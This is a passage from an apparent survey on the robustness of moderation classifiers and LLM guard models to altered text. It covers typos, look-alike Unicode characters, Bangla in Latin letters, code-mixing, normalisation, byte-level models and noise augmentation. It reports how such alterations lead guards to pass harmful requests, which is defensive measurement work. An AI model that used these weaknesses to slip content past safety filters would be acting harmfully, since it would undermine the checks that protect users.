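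Misses were by far the most common after informal rewriting, which changes the wording as well as the characters. The test itself may explain part of this, since rewriting a request can remove some of what made it harmful. The rest would mean that this guard handles damaged spelling better than unfamiliar wording.

Chinese writing has no letters to swap, so it needs a different kind of test. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026) pairs ordinary Chinese texts with versions in which some characters have changed, and compares the verdicts of 12 models on both. When a model had labelled the original correctly, it also labelled the altered version correctly in 75.7% of cases. The net loss of accuracy must be smaller than the remaining 24.3%, because this measure leaves out verdicts that changed from wrong to right. The models missed more harmful texts after the changes, and the share of benign texts they labelled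 harmful rose by 5.6 points. That rise cannot be due to one set of benign texts being harder to begin with, because each altered text is paired with its original.

### Bangla in Latin letters

Random typos only approximate how people write. Many speakers of Bangla write it online in Latin letters, with no standard spelling, or mix it with words from other languages. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) tests how this affects moderation, using 2,049 requests, 1,351 of them unsafe. Each request appears in Bangla script, in Latin letters, and in a mixed form in which English, Hindi or Urdu words replace about 40% of the original words.

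| System | Unsafe passed, Bangla script | Unsafe passed, mixed | Unsafe passed, Latin letters | Safe flagged, Bangla script | Safe flagged, Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six language models, average | 47.0% | 49.1% | 63.4% | 0.8% | 1.9% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% | 2.3% | 5.6% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% | 10.6% | 4.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% | 1.0% | 19.8% |

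The mixed form replaced two words in five but had little effect. Writing the text in Latin letters kept every word, yet PolyGuard and IndicGuard, a guard for ten Indian languages, missed roughly twice as many harmful requests. Even among the most severe requests, such as those about suicide or weapons, the share that IndicGuard flagged fell from 83.6% to 48.5%, and PolyGuard's fell from 83.8% to 55.5%.

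IndicGuard flagged fewer safe and unsafe requests, as if it could not read most of the text. Llama Guard 3 caught 5.5 percentage points more of the unsafe requests, but it also flagged a fifth of the safe ones, compared with 1% in Bangla script. Because the safe requests were the same in every form, this is stronger evidence than the Russian test that Llama Guard models can flag text because it looks odd.

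Latin letters are not inherently harder for language models, since gpt-oss-120b explained more derogatory Bangla expressions correctly in the earlier study when the whole question was in Latin letters. The effect of the script also varied widely among the six language models in this test. Gemma 4 passed 47.4% of unsafe requests in Bangla script and 49.1% in Latin letters, while Command A+ passed 49.2% in Bangla script and 87.8% in Latin letters.

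A translation model produced the study's Latin versions, and nobody checked them, so they may differ from what people actually write. Of the 698 safe requests, 576 are customer complaints that the team made by putting product reviews into fixed templates, so the false alarm rates mostly reflect one narrow kind of text.

The templates matter even more for the team's own classifier, also called BanglaShield, which let through at most 1% of unsafe requests in any form. The team trained it on the same six sources used for the test, and one of them supplies most of the safe examples. The classifier could therefore do well partly by recognising customer complaints, much as Fomin's detectors could by recognising datasets.

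### When a post goes to a reviewer

So far every text has been either flagged or passed. Many services also have human reviewers, which changes the effect of altered text. Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026), in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, trained a multilingual BERT model to detect hate speech in English. Its score $s$ decides what happens to a post:

$$\text{allow if } s < 0.031, \quad \text{flag if } s > 0.80, \quad \text{otherwise send to review}$$

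The team chose these thresholds on 738 English posts to require the fewest reviews while allowing at most 5% of hateful posts and flagging at most 10% of harmless ones. They then tested the same thresholds on 3,017 other posts in English, Tamil, and a mixture of the two.

| | English | Tamil-English | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts allowed | 4.0% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Harmless posts flagged | 6.9% | 10.4% | 6.0% |
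| Posts sent to review | 13.8% | 29.7% | 63.7% |
| Different action than for the English version | – | 26.5% | 55.7% |

Mixing the languages changed the outcome for more than a quarter of the posts, but the classifier did not allow hateful posts more often. It allows a post only if the score is very close to zero. Unfamiliar wording seems to have made such scores rarer, so more posts fell in the wide middle range and went to a reviewer. Almost two thirds of the posts written only in Tamil, which was not used to train the classifier on hate speech, fell in that range. This looks like the drift towards a cautious guess that Kang and colleagues described for images, though scores that only became more erratic could also fall in such a wide range.

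Reviewers would have to read 2,970 of every 10,000 posts in the mixed version, compared with 1,380 in English. In the mixed version, the system sent 34% of the harmless posts it had allowed in English to review, and it flagged 28% of the harmless posts it had sent to review in English. One post that it allowed in English but flagged in the mixed version merely states that Pacific Islanders are an indigenous racial group. People who mix languages every day would have more of their posts delayed or removed than people who write standard English.

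Other classifiers failed differently under the same procedure. MetaHateBERT, which the team did not train further, flagged 2.9% of harmless posts in English and 43.6% in the mixed version. HateBERT sent every post to review in both versions, so it avoided automatic errors but did not reduce the amount of review needed.

The team also tried sending a post to review whenever its English and mixed versions led to different actions. The share of hateful posts allowed fell to 0.3% and the share of harmless posts flagged fell to 4.6%, but the share of posts sent to review rose to 35.5%. A real service would receive only one version and would have to translate it to get the other, which would introduce errors.

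Software generated the altered posts, as in the Bangla study. The team removed about a quarter of them for poor quality, and those may have included the most confusing examples. The results also come from one pair of languages, so the size of the effect could be quite different for other languages.

Confidence thresholds set on clean text can fail on noisy text even when accuracy barely changes. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested general text classifiers on typos, missing accents and similar noise. Typos and mixed noise lowered one classifier's accuracy by only 0.7 to 2.2 points on average. Yet its confidence threshold, calibrated on clean text, failed to meet its guarantee in 9 of 12 noisy conditions. The threshold for another classifier, which had received further training, failed in 11 of 12. These were not moderation models, but a service that acts automatically above a certain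 confidence relies on the same kind of threshold.

### Size, language and exposure

Larger models are not reliably more robust. In the Polish test, GPT-4.1 lost 25 points, while the smaller GPT-4.1-mini lost 7 and the smaller GPT-4.1-nano gained 1. In Russian, the 15-billion-parameter OpenGuardrails missed 40% of the altered harmful requests, while the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard model missed 21%.

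Even within a family, larger models are not consistently less affected by altered characters. Miss rates rose by similar amounts for the three Qwen3Guard models, by 7 points for the smallest, 9 for the middle one and 7 for the largest. The larger ones still missed less of the altered harmful text, but mainly because they had missed less before it was altered. For YuFeng-XGuard, the miss rate rose by 19 points at 0.6 billion parameters and 11 at 8 billion. Size may help when the training data are the same, as it did in the mathematics tests, but it does not make up for differences in what the models have learned.

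The language of the training data is a better guide. According to Krasnodębska and colleagues, Llama Guard officially covers eight languages: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. Polish, Russian and Bangla are not among them. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 missed 43% of harmful Russian requests and 57% of unsafe Bangla ones even with no characters altered. In Polish, typos reduced the performance of PolyGuard-Qwen, which was trained on Polish text, half as much as that of Llama Guard 3. But official support for a language does not guarantee that a model can handle every way of writing it, as IndicGuard's results on text in Latin letters show.

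The clearest evidence for exposure comes from an experiment by Kabir and colleagues. They trained the same small model separately on each of the three written forms of their 7,172 training requests, then tested each trained version on all three forms. The table gives macro-F1 over four severity levels.

| Trained on | Tested on Bangla script | Tested on mixed text | Tested on Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
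| Bangla script | 0.872 | 0.763 | 0.394 |
| Mixed text | 0.812 | 0.859 | 0.429 |
| Latin letters | 0.447 | 0.346 | 0.802 |
| All three | 0.878 | 0.883 | 0.844 |

The first three rows used the same model, requests and labels, so the written form must account for the differences. A model trained on Bangla script lost more than half of its score when the same requests appeared in Latin letters, and one trained on Latin letters did almost as badly on Bangla script. Although the underlying language model's original training had included pairs of texts in both scripts, it still needed labelled examples in each script to classify both well. Training on all three forms did not lower the score on Bangla script, though that version was also trained on three times as many texts.

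## Does cleaning the text or reading it byte by byte help?

Kabir and colleagues trained a classifier on all three written forms of Bangla, and it handled each of them, but few developers have labelled examples of every way text can be altered. Two other remedies do not need such examples. Normalisation rewrites text into a standard form before the classifier reads it. A byte-level classifier has no fixed vocabulary, so an odd spelling cannot split a familiar token into rare ones. In tests, normalisation restored much of the performance lost to altered characters and took very little computing, though careless normalisation also damages harmless text. Byte-level classifiers brought smaller and less consistent gains.

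### One sentence, five steps

Computers store text as numbers, and the Unicode standard assigns a number to each character. Letters that look alike can have different numbers, and some characters are invisible. Suppose a service receives a damaged version of the sentence "The café and library close at nine". The "é" appears as the code a web page uses for it, "library" is in the wide letters used alongside Chinese and Japanese characters, the "о" in "close" is Cyrillic and has an invisible character (shown as ▯) after it, and "nine" has a typo.

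| Step | Text afterwards |
|---|---|
| As received | The caf`&eacute;` and ｌｉｂｒａｒｙ clо▯se at nnie |
| 1. Decode web-page codes | The café and ｌｉｂｒａｒｙ clо▯se at nnie |
| 2. Apply a Unicode standard form | The café and library clо▯se at nnie |
| 3. Remove invisible characters | The café and library clоse at nnie |
| 4. Replace look-alike letters | The café and library close at nnie |
| 5. Correct spelling | The café and library close at nine |

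The order of the cleaning steps matters. Decoding comes first because a code can stand for a character that a later step has to repair. Spelling correction comes last because a corrector would not recognise "close" with a Cyrillic letter in it. The classifier should run only after all the steps, in line with the Open Source Security Foundation's advice to normalise strings before checking them.

Even decoding can corrupt ordinary text. Base64, the encoding that caused most of SkillGate's false alarms, uses ordinary letters, so some English words are also valid base64. A system that decodes everything it can would turn "city" into "r+r". It is safer to decode only where the format is clear, and to keep the original text.

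### Standard forms

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of equivalence between characters. Canonically equivalent sequences, such as "é" as one character and "e" followed by a separate accent, should always look and behave the same. Compatibility equivalence is looser and covers characters that differ in appearance, such as a wide "ｌ" and an ordinary "l".

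The procedure splits each character into its parts, sorts any accents into a fixed order and, in two of the four standard forms, joins the parts again. NFC, one of those two, uses only canonical equivalence. The other, NFKC, uses both kinds and therefore changes much more:

| Received | After NFC | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| e + separate accent | é | é |
| ｌ (wide letter) | ｌ | l |
| 𝔗 (mathematical letter) | 𝔗 | T |
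| 2⁵ | 2⁵ | 25 |
| 1½ | 1½ | 11⁄2 |
| о (Cyrillic) | о | о |

NFKC turns 2⁵ into 25 and 1½ into 11⁄2. The Unicode Consortium warns that this form "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". Moderation can often tolerate such errors, since a wrong quantity in a harmless recipe doesn't make it harmful, but a classifier that screens chemistry or mathematics could lose information it needs. *Data interference* (2025), a paper on text collections, uses NFKC anyway and proposes storing the lost details separately.

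None of the four forms changes ASCII, the set of unaccented English letters, digits and common symbols. Normalisation therefore leaves most program code unchanged, but it also doesn't correct "cl0se" written with a zero. When a guard checks a chatbot's reply as it arrives, one piece may end in "e" and the next begin with a separate accent. Each piece can be in NFC while the combined text is not, so the system has to normalise again around the join.

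### Invisible characters

Removing every invisible character is simple and works well for English. The detector of AI-written text in *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) removes the whole Unicode category of format characters. Other languages need some of these characters. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) gives the example of a Persian word that means "a letter" with an invisible non-joiner in the middle and "names of" without it. In Sinhala, the usual spelling of "Sri Lanka" contains an invisible joiner, and "Sri" looks wrong without it.

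Many emoji depend on the same joiner. According to the Unicode Consortium, the woman astronaut emoji is a woman, a joiner and a rocket, and the pirate flag is a black flag, a joiner, and a skull and crossbones. Removing the joiner splits a playful pirate flag into two separate symbols, which a classifier could rate as more threatening.

A better rule keeps these characters where they have a function. The Unicode Consortium recommends allowing the non-joiner between letters that would otherwise connect, as in Persian, and in certain letter combinations of Indian scripts. The Consortium wrote this rule for identifiers such as user names, but a moderation system could apply it to whole messages if the system also kept joiners between emoji. The system would remove an invisible character inside the English word "close" because it has no function there.

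### Look-alike letters

Standard forms don't change the Cyrillic "о" to the Latin "o" because they are different letters, even though they look alike. The Unicode Consortium publishes a list of such look-alikes, which contains about 6,565 characters according to *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, by the developer paultendo. A program can use the list to compute a "skeleton" of a string. It splits accented characters, removes invisible ones, replaces each remaining character with a representative of its look-alike group, and splits accented characters again. Two strings with the same skeleton can be mistaken for each other.

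A skeleton is useful for comparing strings but a poor replacement for the text. The procedure turns the digit 1 into the letter "l", so "page 11" becomes "page ll". It would also turn the Russian word "сор" ("litter") into the English-looking "cop". The list and NFKC disagree on 31 characters, according to the title of paultendo's article, so the result can depend on which is applied first. The Unicode Consortium compares skeletons to hash codes and says they are not for display.

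The same standard offers a way to protect ordinary Russian. If $S(c)$ is the set of scripts in which character $c$ occurs, the scripts of a word $w$ are

$$S(w) = \bigcap_{c \in w} S(c)$$

The word "clоse" mixes scripts because four of its letters are Latin and one is Cyrillic. A system that replaces look-alikes only in mixed-script words would repair "clоse" and leave the all-Cyrillic "сор" alone. But it would miss an English word written entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes, such as the standard's example, "ѕсоре".

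A short list can work better than a complete one. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested this on detectors of AI-written text, which are not moderation classifiers but depend on tokens in a similar way. Its cleaning procedure removed invisible characters, used a table of 47 pairs to replace look-alike characters, and applied NFKC. One detector wrongly called 98.5% of human texts with invisible characters machine-written, and cleaning reduced this to 1.0%. On texts with look-alikes, cleaning restored the rate at which detectors caught AI writing to between 86% and 104% of its original level. The range was 16% to 91% where the alteration had also swapped words, because a character table can't restore the original words.

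The full Unicode list repaired 98.0% of the substituted characters in this study, compared with 61.8% for the short table. But it did not restore detection, and it increased false accusations on unaltered human text for four of nine detectors, while the short table increased them for none. The full list probably does harm by rewriting correct characters, such as the digit 1.

Removing accents carries the same risk. *DeBERTa-ConPara* strips every combining mark, which turns "café" into "cafe" and does little harm in English. In Polish, it would remove accents from every message, a change that Krasnodębska and colleagues used deliberately to make their test harder. In Hindi, where some vowels are combining marks, it would delete parts of words.

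### Correcting spelling

Correcting spelling requires guessing what the writer meant. In *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation*, a 2022 study from Facebook, Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues count 26 dictionary words that are one edit away from "like", including "bike", "Mike" and an antisemitic slur. A corrector that uses only spelling could therefore erase a slur or create one. It could also change an unfamiliar name into a common word, or the command `ls`, which lists files, into "is". In a noise string, it might change "lampo" to "lamp" and make the string look more like prose.

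A model that reads the surrounding words can better guess what an altered word originally was. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) pairs toxic Korean sentences with altered versions so that a language model can be trained to restore the originals. However, this adds a second model that can make mistakes before the text reaches the classifier.

An operator can limit the damage from all five steps by scoring both the original and the cleaned text and using the higher score. A repair that hides something harmful then can't lower the score below that of the original. This requires a second run of the classifier and may cause more false alarms. If each version alone would trigger a false alarm for 2% of harmless texts, using both would trigger one for between 2% and 4%.

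### What Facebook recovered

Bhalerao and colleagues built a cleaning procedure around ten types of alteration that they found in public Facebook posts or earlier research. Three put a character, a space or an invisible character between letters, and two replace letters with look-alikes. The other five are extra punctuation, random spaces, neighbouring keys, swapped letters, and repeated or missing vowels.

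Two fixed rules handle the first five types. The first joins runs of single letters separated by spaces, then deletes any symbol that appears as every second character of a word. The second replaces look-alikes with the letters they resemble, using Unicode's list and 38 combinations of symbols. Both rules suit social media better than code. For example, one of the 38 combinations turns "()" into "o", so `close()` would become `closeo`.

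For the other five types, the team designed word vectors that change little when the spelling changes little. It compares each word with a few hundred index words chosen to have different spellings. The similarity of two different words $a$ and $b$ is

$$\text{sim}(a,b) = \frac{\min(\text{length}_a, \text{length}_b)}{L(a,b)}$$

where $L$ is the number of single-letter insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. With only two index words, "liberty" and "nine", the word "library" gets the values (2.3, 0.7), the misspelling "libary" gets (3.0, 0.8) and "nice" gets (0.8, 4.0). The misspelling lands near the correct word and far from the unrelated one. A small network then learns from neighbouring words how to turn these values into a vector that also reflects meaning.

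The weakness is that a one-letter difference can matter. The team expects "probable" and "provable" to get the same values.

The test used a classifier for engagement bait, meaning posts that beg for likes or comments. These posts break a platform's rules but are hardly dangerous. The team altered every word longer than two letters in the test posts. The table gives the AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random bait post above a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. FastText, the main comparison, builds a word's vector from short sequences of its letters.

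| Word vectors or model | Original posts | Altered posts | Altered posts after both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.713 | 0.612 | 0.649 |
| FastText, 5,000 posts | 0.761 | 0.632 | 0.723 |
| FastText, 10,000 posts | 0.790 | 0.635 | 0.751 |
| Facebook's spelling-aware vectors | 0.704 (with rules) | – | 0.673 |

The two rules recovered three quarters of the loss with the larger FastText model and a little over a third with BERT. They changed the scores on original posts by at most 0.002, but such rules are least likely to do damage on English Facebook posts.

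The new vectors lost the least, 0.031, but started from the lowest score. FastText with the same rules did better on altered posts than the new vectors did on unaltered ones. The simple rules contributed more to the improvement than the new vectors did. The paper's summary makes the vectors look like the main source because it compares the new vectors after cleaning with FastText before cleaning.

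The rules also had an advantage because the team had written them for exactly the alterations in the test. Bhalerao and colleagues warn that a system that reverses altered spellings can expose people who use them to escape surveillance by repressive governments.

The team applied the rules to both the training and the test posts. *DeBERTa-ConPara* reports that cleaning the training data was a mistake, because it removed altered examples that the detector would have learned from. The final detector trains on raw text and cleans only the text it classifies. The two results are compatible, since Facebook's training posts contained no added alterations for cleaning to remove.

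### Blocks of one to four bytes

An alternative to cleaning the text is to use a byte-level model, which has no tokeniser and reads text as bytes, or numbers from 0 to 255. An English letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter two and most emoji four. Every character consists of bytes, so none is outside the model's vocabulary.

The best-known moderation model of this kind served Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that has scored comments for toxicity since 2017. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe how it builds something like word pieces as it reads:

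1. It turns each byte into a vector and blends it with those of its neighbours.
2. It divides the text into blocks of one byte, then separately into blocks of two, three and four, and combines the vectors in each block into one.
3. It gives each block a score $p$ for how useful it is.
4. At each byte position $i$, it mixes the four blocks that contain that byte, with more weight on higher scores.
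5. It averages neighbouring positions, which halves the length of the sequence.

If $x_{b,i}$ is the vector of the block of size $b$ at position $i$, the mixture is

$$\hat{x}_i = \sum_{b=1}^{4} P_{b,i}\, x_{b,i}, \qquad P_{b,i} = \frac{e^{p_{b,i}}}{\sum_{c=1}^{4} e^{p_{c,i}}}$$

For the first "r" in "library", the blocks are "r", "br", "rar" and "libr". With scores of 0, 1, 0 and 2, "libr" gets 61% of the weight, "br" 22% and the other two 8% each. If someone mistypes the "a" that follows, only "rar" changes. A missing or extra letter is harder to handle because it shifts the boundaries of all later blocks. The blending in the first step probably softens this effect.

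The resulting sequence goes through an ordinary transformer. The two versions have 102 million and 268 million parameters. Both were trained first on general web pages and about 4.6 billion messages and comments, then on 38 million records with toxicity labels.

### Gains and exceptions

Lees and colleagues compared the model with mT5, a multilingual model that uses tokens, and a multilingual BERT with a custom vocabulary built from online comments.

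| Test | Byte-level, 102M | Byte-level, 268M | mT5, 148M | mT5, 278M | Comment BERT, 235M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments in 12 languages, AUC | 0.910 | 0.919 | 0.878 | 0.906 | 0.840 |
| Comments that mix languages, AUC | 0.876 | 0.902 | 0.866 | 0.873 | 0.811 |
| Hate expressed with emoji, accuracy | 90.0% | 90.8% | 86.0% | 86.8% | – |
| Hateful tweets, macro-F1 | 0.533 | 0.551 | 0.539 | 0.577 | 0.518 |
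| Comments on identity groups, accuracy on the worst group | 82.6% | – | 81.8% | – | – |

Byte-level models show their clearest advantage in the emoji row. All the models in that row had further training on examples of emoji-based hate, and even the smaller byte-level model beat an mT5 model more than twice its size. It also beat the previous best model, which was built for English and reached 87.9%.

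The byte-level model loses most or all of its advantage in the last two rows, which test shifted data. The tweets came from a different source and were labelled for hate against women and immigrants instead of general toxicity. The larger mT5 model did best on them, although Lees and colleagues write that their model matched or beat strong baselines under all conditions. On comments about identity groups, the byte-level model led by less than a point. Removing the tokeniser does little to help when the spelling is normal and the subject or the labelling policy has changed.

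To test altered spelling, the team replaced between 0% and 50% of the letters in English comments with readable substitutes such as digits and symbols. The models performed about equally on unaltered comments, and the byte-level model did best at every level of alteration. But every model, including the byte-level one, got steadily worse as more letters were replaced. The character-reading model that Tao and colleagues tested was also vulnerable.

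The byte-level model regained its original AUC of 0.860 only after further training on comments with 30% of the letters altered. After the same training, the smaller mT5 model reached 0.845, which was 0.021 below its score on unaltered comments. Most of the recovery therefore came from training on altered text, and reading bytes added a modest amount.

The comparison with mT5 also doesn't isolate the effect of reading bytes instead of tokens, because mT5 was not trained on the billions of comments. But the comments alone do not explain the byte-level model's results, because the comment BERT was trained on them too and did worse than mT5 on all three tests that included both models.

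### The price of longer sequences

"The library closes at nine" has 26 bytes but about five tokens. A transformer's attention layers compare every position with every other, so they make 676 comparisons for the bytes and 25 for the tokens. Halving the byte sequence to 13 positions, as Perspective's model does, reduces the comparisons to 169. The rest of the work grows in proportion to length, so halving reduces it from about five times the token version's work to less than three times.

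Lees and colleagues measured how their changes affected training speed. A plain byte-level model completed 18.3 training steps per second. Block scoring and halving raised this to 26.5, and removing the half of the network that generates text raised it to 32.9. The larger version ran at 15.0.

In a load test, the smaller model had a median response time of 45 milliseconds at 1,000 requests per second on one of Google's TPU chips. The larger one, which Jigsaw put into service for ten languages in December 2021, took about 200 milliseconds with light traffic. Both are fast enough to check a comment before it appears, and much faster than the reasoning guard that Na timed. The extra processing matters more for a guard with billions of parameters, or for long documents. It also varies by language, because 512 bytes, the maximum length in the model's initial training, hold about 512 English letters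 but only 256 Cyrillic ones.

### Byte-level models after Perspective

Jigsaw will close Perspective on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It cites lower demand for a standalone tool and offers no direct help with moving to another service. Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026).

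They have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can still study those, but nobody will be able to alter a text and see how the score changes. Older tests of this kind are already hard to interpret because Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers. In one set of prompts, a later version changed about 10,000 labels from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 from non-toxic to toxic.

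A search for byte-level moderation models from 2025 and 2026 found no successor. The closest match was *Token-free Models for Sarcasm Detection* (2025), which applies the idea to a different classification task. Most guards are now built from existing language models, which use tokens, and this probably explains the lack of newer byte-level guards better than response times do. A developer building a byte-level guard would first need a byte-level language model of similar quality.

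Such models are improving. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) presents models of 350 million to 1.3 billion parameters that read bytes and learn how to group them. The paper reports that they are more robust than token-based models to typos, changed capitals and changed formatting, and that a 680-million-parameter version outperformed a Llama model about twice its size. *Byte Language Models* (2026) instead keeps every byte separate throughout the network and tries to reduce computation in other ways, such as activating only part of the network for each byte.

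*Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) proposes a compromise that would suit existing guards better. It keeps the tokeniser and its short sequences but builds each token's vector from its bytes, much as Facebook's vectors reflected the letters in a word. The tokeniser would still cut "apepl" into three fragments, but a rare fragment would start with a vector related to those of similarly spelled tokens.

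## Does training on noisy text help, and what does it cost?

Perspective's byte-level model regained all the performance it had lost on altered spelling only after further training on altered comments. This method, called augmentation, adds altered copies of labelled texts to the training data. It usually helps a classifier catch harmful text altered in the ways the training covered, but it helps much less with other alterations. It also often makes the classifier flag more harmless text.

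### Altered copies with both labels

A developer starts with a labelled text, such as "The library closes at nine", labelled harmless. A program applies a randomly chosen alteration, which might give "The libary closes at nien". It stores the copy with a note of which text it came from and the original's label, so nobody has to label the copy. After the program has done this for perhaps a tenth of the training data, the developer mixes the copies with the originals and trains the classifier as usual.

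The note of origin matters for testing. If a text is in the training data and its altered copy is in the test data, the classifier can label the copy correctly just by recognising the text. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a guard from Astroware AI, therefore keeps a text, its altered copies and its translations together, either all in the training data or all in the test data.

Developers mostly worry about disguised harmful text, so they may add noise only to the harmful training texts. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless texts, and ten of each already have odd spelling.

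| Training data | Altered and harmful | Altered and harmless | Harmful share of altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Plus altered copies of 200 harmful texts | 210 | 10 | 95% |
| Plus altered copies of 200 harmful and 200 harmless texts | 210 | 210 | 50% |

With the data in the second row, a classifier that labels every altered text as harmful gets 95% of the altered texts right. In real traffic, where most misspelt messages are harmless, the same rule would mislabel nearly all of them. Training on the data in the third row doesn't reward this rule, and neither does training on the harmless twins described earlier.

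An early design of HaloGuard translated only the harmful texts, and the guard then gave near-maximum scores to harmless sentences in non-Latin scripts, including the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". The team now translates harmful and harmless texts in pairs. It also applies the same encodings, formats and character changes to both, so that none of them predicts the label.

A classifier can learn such a false cue from very few examples. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted actors' names in film reviews and trained GPT-2, a language model, to label the reviews positive or negative. One name appeared only in positive training reviews and another only in negative ones. With the names in 0.3% of the training reviews, accuracy fell by 33 percentage points on test reviews where the name appeared with the opposite label. At 1%, the model got all of those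 reviews wrong. Even a name that appeared in 0.1% of the reviews, and matched its usual label only 80% of the time, lowered accuracy by 4 points. A name is easier to learn as a cue than misspelling in general, because it always produces the same tokens, but an inserted symbol or an invisible character can be just as easy to learn.

### Eight alterations in one guard

Oblakov and colleagues altered both harmful and harmless texts to train HiveTraceGuard-Pro, their small guard model for Russian and English. Of its 464,092 training texts, 38,729 are altered copies made by the team. The eight types of alteration are random capitals, inserted symbols, replaced symbols, invisible characters, digits in place of letters, Latin in place of Cyrillic letters, the wrong keyboard layout and phonetic spelling.

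The balance is good for users' requests, since about 45% of the augmented requests are harmful, compared with 42% of all requests. The 45% figure includes some attack prompts and harmless rewrites that the team added in the same step. For chatbots' replies the figures are 63% and 41%, so an odd appearance still predicts harm to some extent. The team tested altered requests but not altered replies, so it isn't known whether this imbalance causes false alarms.

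In the matched comparison described earlier, alteration raised this guard's false positive rate from 5.3% to 13.9% and its false negative rate from 4.1% to 12.3%. A single figure that takes both errors into account is the share of harmful texts that the guard flags minus the share of harmless texts that it flags:

$$\text{separation} = (1 - \text{FNR}) - \text{FPR}$$

A guard that flags everything or nothing has a separation of 0. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) uses the same difference to study how often chatbots refuse encoded requests. A chatbot that refuses everything gets a perfect result on a test that contains only harmful requests. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's separation falls from 0.91 on the unaltered requests to 0.74 on the altered ones, even though its training included most of these alterations.

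### When the training noise matches the test

Text typed with the wrong keyboard layout shows how closely the training noise may have to match the test noise. Someone who types the Russian word "библиотека" ("library") with the keyboard set to English gets ",b,kbjntrf". The program that made the training examples replaced "б" and several other letters with punctuation, as a real keyboard does. The program that made the test examples left five of these letters in Cyrillic, which gives "бbбkbjntrf".

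With this mismatch, an early version of the guard missed 67.5% of the harmful requests written in the wrong keyboard layout. The team changed the training program to match the test and later rebalanced the altered examples, and the released guard misses 12.5%. The two versions also differ in other ways, so this was not a controlled comparison. The fix also made the training examples less like what a real keyboard produces, so the guard may do worse on text that people type.

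The released guard also flags 26.2% of harmless requests in the wrong layout. The version just before it missed 6.1% of the harmful ones but flagged 35.8% of the harmless ones. Its separation was 0.58, compared with 0.61 for the released guard, so the final rebalancing mostly traded false positives for missed harmful requests. The 67.5% figure comes without a false positive rate, so we can't tell how much of the earlier improvement was a similar trade.

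Oblakov and colleagues later tried six more rounds of added data and one change to the training objective, but none reduced both errors on altered text. Three rounds added difficult harmless replies and closely matched pairs, which reduced one error but increased the other. The team also considered training on labels from a model with 32 billion parameters, but dropped the idea after testing it on a sample of requests in the wrong layout. That model flagged 82.7% of the harmless requests, compared with 25.3% for the small guard.

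The team rejected one round because it raised the share of altered harmful requests that the guard missed from 9.7% to 11.6%, and the team's rule allowed no such increase. The same round lowered the false positive rate from 26.2% to 22.2% on wrong-layout requests, and from 61% to 20% on a public test of harmless requests that sound harmful. An operator with mostly harmless traffic might accept 19 more misses per 1,000 altered harmful requests in return for these reductions in false alarms.

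All these experiments used a 0.6-billion-parameter model, so the trade-off could come from the model's size rather than its training data. In the comparison of 15 guards described earlier, the largest Qwen3Guard model had a separation of 0.80 on altered requests and the smallest had 0.67. This suggests that a larger model can reduce both errors, although the failure of the 32-billion-parameter model shows that size alone is not enough.

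### Alterations outside the training data

Three of the alterations the team tested never appeared in its augmented training copies. For each alteration, the table gives the number of training copies and the separation on the test.

| Alteration | Training copies | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| All lower case | 0 | 0.92 |
| Inserted symbols | 6,474 | 0.82 |
| Latin in place of Cyrillic letters | 3,566 | 0.79 |
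| All capitals | 0 | 0.76 |
| Symbols in place of letters | 6,299 | 0.75 |
| Random capitals | 6,163 | 0.67 |
| Wrong keyboard layout | 3,548 | 0.61 |
| Informal rewriting | 0 | 0.59 |

The three alterations not used in training are at the top, middle and bottom of the ranking, so the number of training copies does not explain the order. Converting to lower case hardly changes most messages. Text in all capitals resembles the random capitals in the training data, which may have helped. Informal rewriting changes the wording, which none of the eight alterations used in training does. The results fit with robustness transferring to alterations similar to those used in training, but the alterations also differ in difficulty.

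A better test is to remove one alteration from the training data and keep the rest. Oblakov and colleagues did this with text typed in the wrong keyboard layout, using an earlier version of their guard. The share of harmful wrong-layout requests that the guard missed rose from 35.7% to 62.6%, so training on the other alterations was a poor substitute for training on this one.

Tao and colleagues found a similar limit in models that turn sentences into vectors. Training on altered characters made the vectors more stable only against altered characters. Training on a mixture of character, word and keyboard noise gave the same protection and also kept the models robust to changes in words. A developer who doesn't know which alterations to expect therefore has good reason to train on several kinds.

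The team also trained language models on noisy text and measured how much noise changed their output probabilities, on a scale where 0 means no change. With 10% character noise, the change fell from 0.30 to 0.17, while the effect of word noise stayed at about 0.17. The improvement carried over to practical tasks only if they used all the probabilities, not just the most likely answer. So a guard's scores could become more stable under noise without many of its verdicts changing.

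Informal rewriting is also the hardest of these alterations to add to training data. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) notes that a program can easily alter characters or words but has difficulty adding noise to whole sentences. A language model can rewrite sentences, but someone then has to check that a rewritten harmful request is still harmful, which is rarely necessary for copies with misspelt words.

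### Learning new alterations one at a time

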